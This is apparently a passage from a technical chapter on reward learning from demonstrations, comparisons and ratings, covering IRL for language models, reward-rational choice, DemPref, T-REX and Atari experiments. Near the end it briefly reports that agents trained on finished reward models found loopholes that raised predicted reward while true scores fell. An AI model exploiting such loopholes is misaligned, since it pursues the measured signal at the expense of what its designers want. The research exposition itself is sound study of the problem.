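If a discriminator is trained with the expert's responses as positive examples and the model's own as negative ones, it can tell them apart by style and learn nothing about quality. The expert may be a person or a much stronger model, with favourite verbs and a typical layout. Sun and van der Schaar therefore fine-tuned the model on the expert's responses, then used the fine-tuned model's responses as positive examples and those from the model before fine-tuning as negative ones. This worked better than using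 the expert's responses directly.

With this choice, the best possible discriminator gives the reward

r(x, y) = log [π_SFT(y | x) / π_0(y | x)],

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model. A response that became four times as likely gets log 4, or about 1.4. The reward therefore favours whatever fine-tuning made more likely. It leaves out the habits that the model failed to pick up, but those it learned along with the substance still count as improvements.

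The experiments used GPT-4's responses as demonstrations and small models as learners, with GPT-2 for harmlessness and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for helpfulness. Sun and van der Schaar compared their reward with a Bradley–Terry reward trained on an existing set of preferences. They used each reward to select the best of many responses from the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4 compared the selected responses.

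| Task | Demonstration reward wins | Ties | Preference reward wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The reward learned from demonstrations did better on one task and slightly worse on the other, without using any human comparisons. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so this reward may have benefited from favoring GPT-4's style. On helpfulness, the responses picked by each reward beat ordinary responses from the fine-tuned model more than 93% of the time.

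### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is itself a form of IRL, so a fine-tuned model already contains a reward for each token. The proof uses inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), a maximum-entropy method that searches for a Q-function instead of a reward. Without discounting, it maximises

J(Q) = E[Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s′))] − E[V(s_0)],

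where the sum runs over the tokens of the expert's response and s_0 is the prompt. Adding and subtracting V(s) inside the sum splits it into

Σ (Q(s, a) − V(s)) + Σ (V(s) − V(s′)).

In the maximum-entropy model, Q(s, a) − V(s) is log π(a | s), so the first sum is the log-probability of the expert's response. In the second, each value cancels with the next until only V(s_0) remains, since the value at the end of the response is zero. This cancels the last term of J, leaving

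J(Q) = E[Σ log π(a | s)].

Supervised fine-tuning maximises exactly this quantity. The reward that belongs to Q is r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), and rearranging gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The log-probability of each token is therefore a shaped version of the reward, and an agent can train on it without knowing V.

The result is less informative about the expert's goals than it sounds, because any policy is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities. If the expert opens every answer with a compliment, the recovered reward is higher for answers that do so, and the proof gives no way to distinguish this habit from the intention to help. Armstrong and Mindermann warned about this explanation, in which the demonstrator wants to do exactly what she does.

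Nor can this reward alone improve the model. With an entropy bonus, the best policy for it is the fine-tuned model itself. Without the bonus, training favours very short answers, because log-probabilities are never positive and each further token lowers the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probabilities of a checkpoint π_ref, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

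r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s).

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 in the second half of fine-tuning gets a reward of log 2, or 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.3 to 0.1 gets −1.10. The sum over a response is almost the reward that Sun and van der Schaar's ideal discriminator would give, except that the comparison is with the halfway checkpoint instead of the original model.

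Li and colleagues fine-tuned four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat the fine-tuned ones 55% to 67% of the time on three sets of prompts. When the reward was the log-probabilities alone, 11 of the 12 win rates were below 50%. The equivalence proof covers this second reward. Subtracting the checkpoint isn't potential shaping, because it changes the total reward of different responses by different amounts.

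Their bound on the error of the recovered reward has a similar gap. The bound depends on how far the policy is from the expert's, and it holds only if the method includes a strongly curved penalty on the reward. The equivalence with supervised fine-tuning assumes there is no such penalty, so the bound does not apply in that case.

A reward for each token has a practical advantage. With Mistral 7B, token rewards produced win rates of 59% to 61%, compared with 47% to 50% when the same total reward was given only at the end of the response. In one example, the correct answer multiplies five hours of overtime by 1.2 times the hourly rate. When the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2, the reward dropped at the wrong digit and stayed about the same for most other tokens. A single example doesn't show how reliably the reward identifies errors. The experiments also did not include a reward trained on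 preferences.

### Recovering a reward that researchers know

Patel and colleagues tested IRL for language models against a known reward. They trained models to write less toxic text, using the score of a published toxicity classifier as the reward, and then used IRL to estimate that reward from the models' behaviour. For each prompt, they gave IRL one response from the model before this training and one from the model after it, and treated the second as preferred.

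In these pairs, the response from the trained model counts as better even when it is more toxic, because no person or classifier judges them. The maximum-entropy loss for such a pair is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, so in this setting IRL and preference learning differ only in where the labels come from.

Many rewards fit these pairs equally well. Patel and colleagues try to narrow them down by focusing on "failures", pairs whose responses the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. For these pairs, they require the preferred response to score higher by a larger margin. They report that the resulting rewards are closer to the classifier's score, measured by STARC distance, than the rewards from standard IRL. Language models trained on them became almost as non-toxic as models trained on the classifier itself.

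They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of possible rewards, but this argument is weak. Their reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, so multiplying all the weights by a large enough number satisfies any margin without changing the order of any two responses. If the weights can be any size, the proof rules out only rewards that are too small or that give both responses in a failure pair the same score. The measured distance to the classifier's score is better evidence, and they could measure it only because they chose the reward themselves.

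## Using demonstrations, comparisons and ratings together

A designer can combine demonstrations, comparisons and ratings. Someone teaching a robot to load a dishwasher could load it a few times herself, then compare pairs of the robot's attempts and rate some of them. The demonstrations would quickly lead the robot to roughly the right behaviour, which it might never find by moving at random. The comparisons would correct bad habits the robot had copied from her and cover situations she never demonstrated, such as a plate slipping. The ratings would show how much worse it is to break a glass than to leave a fork behind.

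*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a person comparing clips provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour. But an agent that only imitates demonstrations can't do much better than the demonstrator, and people may not even want it to behave as they do. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Basu and colleagues that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Comparisons can reveal this preference, which can't be learned from recordings of their own driving.

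### Feedback as a choice

To combine different kinds of feedback, a learner needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick options with a higher reward. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options. The function ψ, called the grounding, turns each option into a trajectory of the robot, r is that trajectory's total reward, and a larger β stands for a more reliable person.

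The options in a comparison are the two clips, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The options in a demonstration are all the trajectories the person could have shown, which gives the maximum-entropy model of the expert. The same approach covers emergency stops, where the person chooses between the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is and the one it was about to complete.

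Numerical ratings fit this scheme less well, because a score of 7 isn't a choice between trajectories. Of this kind of feedback, Jeon and colleagues cover only praise and punishment, which they interpret as a judgement of whether the robot did better than the person expected. But ratings can have their own likelihood. If a score y equals the true return G plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, its log-likelihood is −(y − G)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The first term is the negative of regression's squared error, weighted by 1/(2σ²).

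If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply. Training then minimises the sum of the separate losses, and β and σ determine how much each kind of feedback counts.

### A driver's trip and her comparison

The driver in the earlier example takes the main road out of habit. The main road takes five minutes, the shortcut three and a ring road six. The learner has two candidate rewards. Under the "time only" reward, each minute gives a reward of −1. The other candidate adds a penalty of 4 for taking the shortcut, which lowers the shortcut's return from −3 to −7. The learner initially assigns each candidate a probability of 50%.

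The learner first sees the driver take the main road. With β = 1, this choice has a probability of 11% under the time-only reward and 67% under the other reward, so the probability of the time-only reward falls to 0.11/(0.11 + 0.67), or about 15%. The driver then compares recordings of the main road and the shortcut and prefers the shortcut. This answer has a probability of 88% under the time-only reward and 12% under the other, so the probability of the time-only reward rises to 56%.

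The result depends on how the learner models the trip:

| Assumption about the trip | Time only, after the trip | Time only, after the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| She chose among three routes, β = 1 | 15% | 56% |
| She chose among three routes, β = 0.5 | 31% | 77% |
| She didn't know about the shortcut, β = 1 | 50% | 88% |

In the last row, the trip shows only that she prefers the main road to the ring road, and both rewards predict that preference equally well. Jeon and colleagues warn about this risk. In a comparison, the learner knows the options because it presented them, but in a demonstration it has to guess which options the person considered.

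Multiplying likelihoods can also make a learner overconfident when the observations aren't independent. If the driver takes the main road on ten days, the trips may all reflect a single habit. But if the learner treats them as independent, the odds against the time-only reward rise to about 45 million to one, and the driver would have to prefer the shortcut in nine comparisons to outweigh the trips.

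A rating can add information about how large the rewards are. In the earlier example, a teacher who never made mistakes ranked three outcomes the same way whether their rewards were 0, 1 and 1.5 or 0, 1 and 10. Suppose she also rates the best outcome 9, and σ is 2. If her scale matches the learner's, this rating is about 1,000 times as likely under a reward of 10 as under a reward of 1.5, so even a rough rating is enough to tell the two cases apart.

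### When two sources help each other

Combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity about the reward than using either alone only if each source rules out rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues prove a precise version of this for unlimited data. If source X is not at least as informative as source Y, some pair of rewards produces the same data under X but different data under Y, so adding Y to X separates that pair. If Y is also not at least as informative as X, adding X to Y separates another pair, so the combination improves on both.

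Given the ranking of data sources, this condition rarely holds with unlimited data from one environment, so Skalse and colleagues expect more from combining several environments. The condition is much easier to meet with limited data. For example, the driver's trip provides evidence about the ring road, which her comparison did not include, even though enough comparisons would make the trip redundant. Combining demonstrations and comparisons is therefore useful in practice mostly because it saves human time, not because it can identify rewards that unlimited comparisons would leave ambiguous.

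### Which to ask for first

In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, a learner could request either a demonstration or a comparison at each of ten steps. The simulations used four 25 × 25 grids for training and four for testing, with rewards that depended on the cells' colours. Demonstrations were the better choice early on and comparisons later. The learner that used both had lower regret in the test grids than one that used only demonstrations, and it needed fewer queries than one that used only comparisons.

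The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and a demonstration counted as one query, just like a comparison. The learner also judged demonstrations by how much it would learn from them on average but comparisons by the least it could learn, which favours demonstrations. The best time to switch probably depends on the task. In Larian and colleagues' grids, comparisons had not overtaken demonstrations after 20 queries.

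Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. Intuitively, the robot can choose its questions in light of the demonstrations, but a person who demonstrates a task doesn't adapt to what the robot already knows. Their algorithm, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a prior over the reward and then chooses the comparison with the highest information gain:

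gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)].

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answer is. The gain is highest for questions whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. If a car has to find out which merging speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour someone prefers, asking about 24.9 and 25.1 would tell it almost nothing, even though a reliable answer would halve the range. Nobody can tell these speeds apart, so the answer would be nearly random even if the car knew the reward, and the gain would be close to zero. Before the driver's trip, comparing the main road with the shortcut would have a gain of 0.47 bits, while comparing the main road with the ring road would have none. DemPref stops asking when the expected gain is too small to justify another question.

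Bıyık and colleagues tested DemPref in simulations and in two user studies with a robot arm. They report that it learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used only one source of data or used the sources in a different order, and that users preferred it. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) had already found that an earlier version was significantly more efficient than a standard method that chose comparisons without using demonstrations.

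DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its formula for the prior leaves out the denominator of the choice probability, so it favours rewards under which the demonstration has a high return, even if the alternatives have higher returns. The main road has a return of −5 under both of the driver's candidate rewards, so with this formula her trip would not change their probabilities.

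### Demonstrations and comparisons in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues combined the two sources in nine Atari games, without the known features that DemPref needs. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game. The agent learned to imitate them and then practised while a reward model learned from comparisons of the agent's clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' system. In one version, the researchers also paired early clips of the agent with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labelled the demonstrations as better. The other versions used the demonstrations only to train the policy.

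A program that knew the game's score made most of the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. A person would need about nine hours to make that many, at the researchers' estimate of 750 per hour. Recording the demonstrations took 12 to 84 minutes per game. Adding them typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The table gives average scores for six of the games. The agents in the last two columns used the same demonstrations and the same learning algorithm.

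| Game | Demonstrator | Agent, learned reward | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Comparisons alone led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a lot before it scores. If the agent never reaches a reward, a teacher who judges by the score has no reason to prefer one clip to another. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where clips differ in score. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a clear improvement. These results are strong evidence for using both sources to train an agent, but weaker evidence that the combination recovers a better reward, because much of the benefit came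 from better exploration.

In Seaquest, the agents never learned to return to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons not showing how much more rescuing divers is worth than shooting enemies. Ratings might supply that information, but the researchers did not test whether ratings would have corrected the problem.

### When one source spoils the other

In Enduro, the demonstrations made the agents worse because the demonstrator played poorly and a term in the training loss kept pulling the agent towards the demonstrated actions. More comparisons raised the score only if the agent had no demonstrations. Gradually removing the loss term during training helped in Enduro but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues could see which setting suited each game because they knew the true scores. A designer without a true reward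 would have to judge the quality of the demonstrations some other way.

The automatic labels had a similar drawback. They helped in the games that require exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the best strategy is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall. The demonstrator never did this, and training on the labels made the reward model score the demonstrator's play higher.

Adding comparisons to good demonstrations can also make agents perform worse. In Private Eye, agents that learned from both did much worse than agents that only imitated the demonstrator, unless the reward model also used the automatic labels. Agents did worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge when people made the comparisons instead of the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator punished deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. Random mistakes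 in 5% to 10% of the labels also contributed to the poor result in that game.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons didn't remove the need to keep labelling. When Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models, the agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while their true scores fell.

### Ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that uses comparisons to learn from mediocre demonstrations. T-REX starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, fits a reward function that gives higher returns to the better ones, and then trains an agent on that reward.

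Suppose three demonstrations show a robot running at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, ranked from worst to best. Standard IRL assumes that all three are roughly what the expert wants, and may settle on a speed of about 2. The ranking shows that faster is better within this range, so the learned reward may keep rising beyond 3, but a reward that peaks at 3 fits the ranking equally well. Whether the agent improves on the best demonstration therefore depends on how the reward model generalises to higher speeds.

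Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated locomotion tasks. In two of them, half-cheetah and Hopper, the agents did significantly better than every set of demonstrations they learned from. They compared T-REX with GAIL, which received all the demonstrations, and with a form of behavioural cloning that received only the best one. Neither baseline used the ranking of the demonstrations, so some of T-REX's advantage may come from this extra information. Unlike GAIL, T-REX did not need data on the demonstrator's actions.

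### Recent attempts with more kinds of feedback

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both approaches to infer what people value. Their algorithms learn a separate reward function for each value and a set of weights on these functions that represents each person's priorities. One of their two simulated tests is route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated. If the fastest route is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choices provide little evidence about whether she cares more about time or money. More demonstrations or comparisons won't help much unless they include choices between a faster route and a cheaper one.

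Metz and colleagues combined all six of their simulated feedback types, including ratings, by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. On the half-cheetah, agents trained on the averaged predictions matched those trained on the best single type. On Walker, they did no better than agents trained on single types did on average, and sometimes worse. A second version gave less weight to more uncertain predictions but did not solve the problem, perhaps because the uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a selection of types works better than combining all six.

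Averaging the predictions of separately trained reward models is different from fitting one model by multiplying the likelihoods of the data sets. Suppose a model trained on ratings correctly predicts that one action is worth 1 more than another, while a model trained on demonstrations that never involved this choice predicts that the first action is worth 3 less. The average is −1, so the agent picks the wrong action. A single model fitted to both data sets would follow the ratings, because the demonstrations contain no evidence against them. Weighting the average by each model's uncertainty corrects such errors only if a model is uncertain where it is wrong, and a model trained on biased feedback may make wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

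Metz and colleagues also generated all six types of feedback from roughly the same range of behaviour, to compare them fairly. This probably limited what the combination could achieve, because the models had similar gaps in their data. In the Atari games that require exploration, demonstrations helped most by taking the agent to situations that comparisons alone would never have covered.
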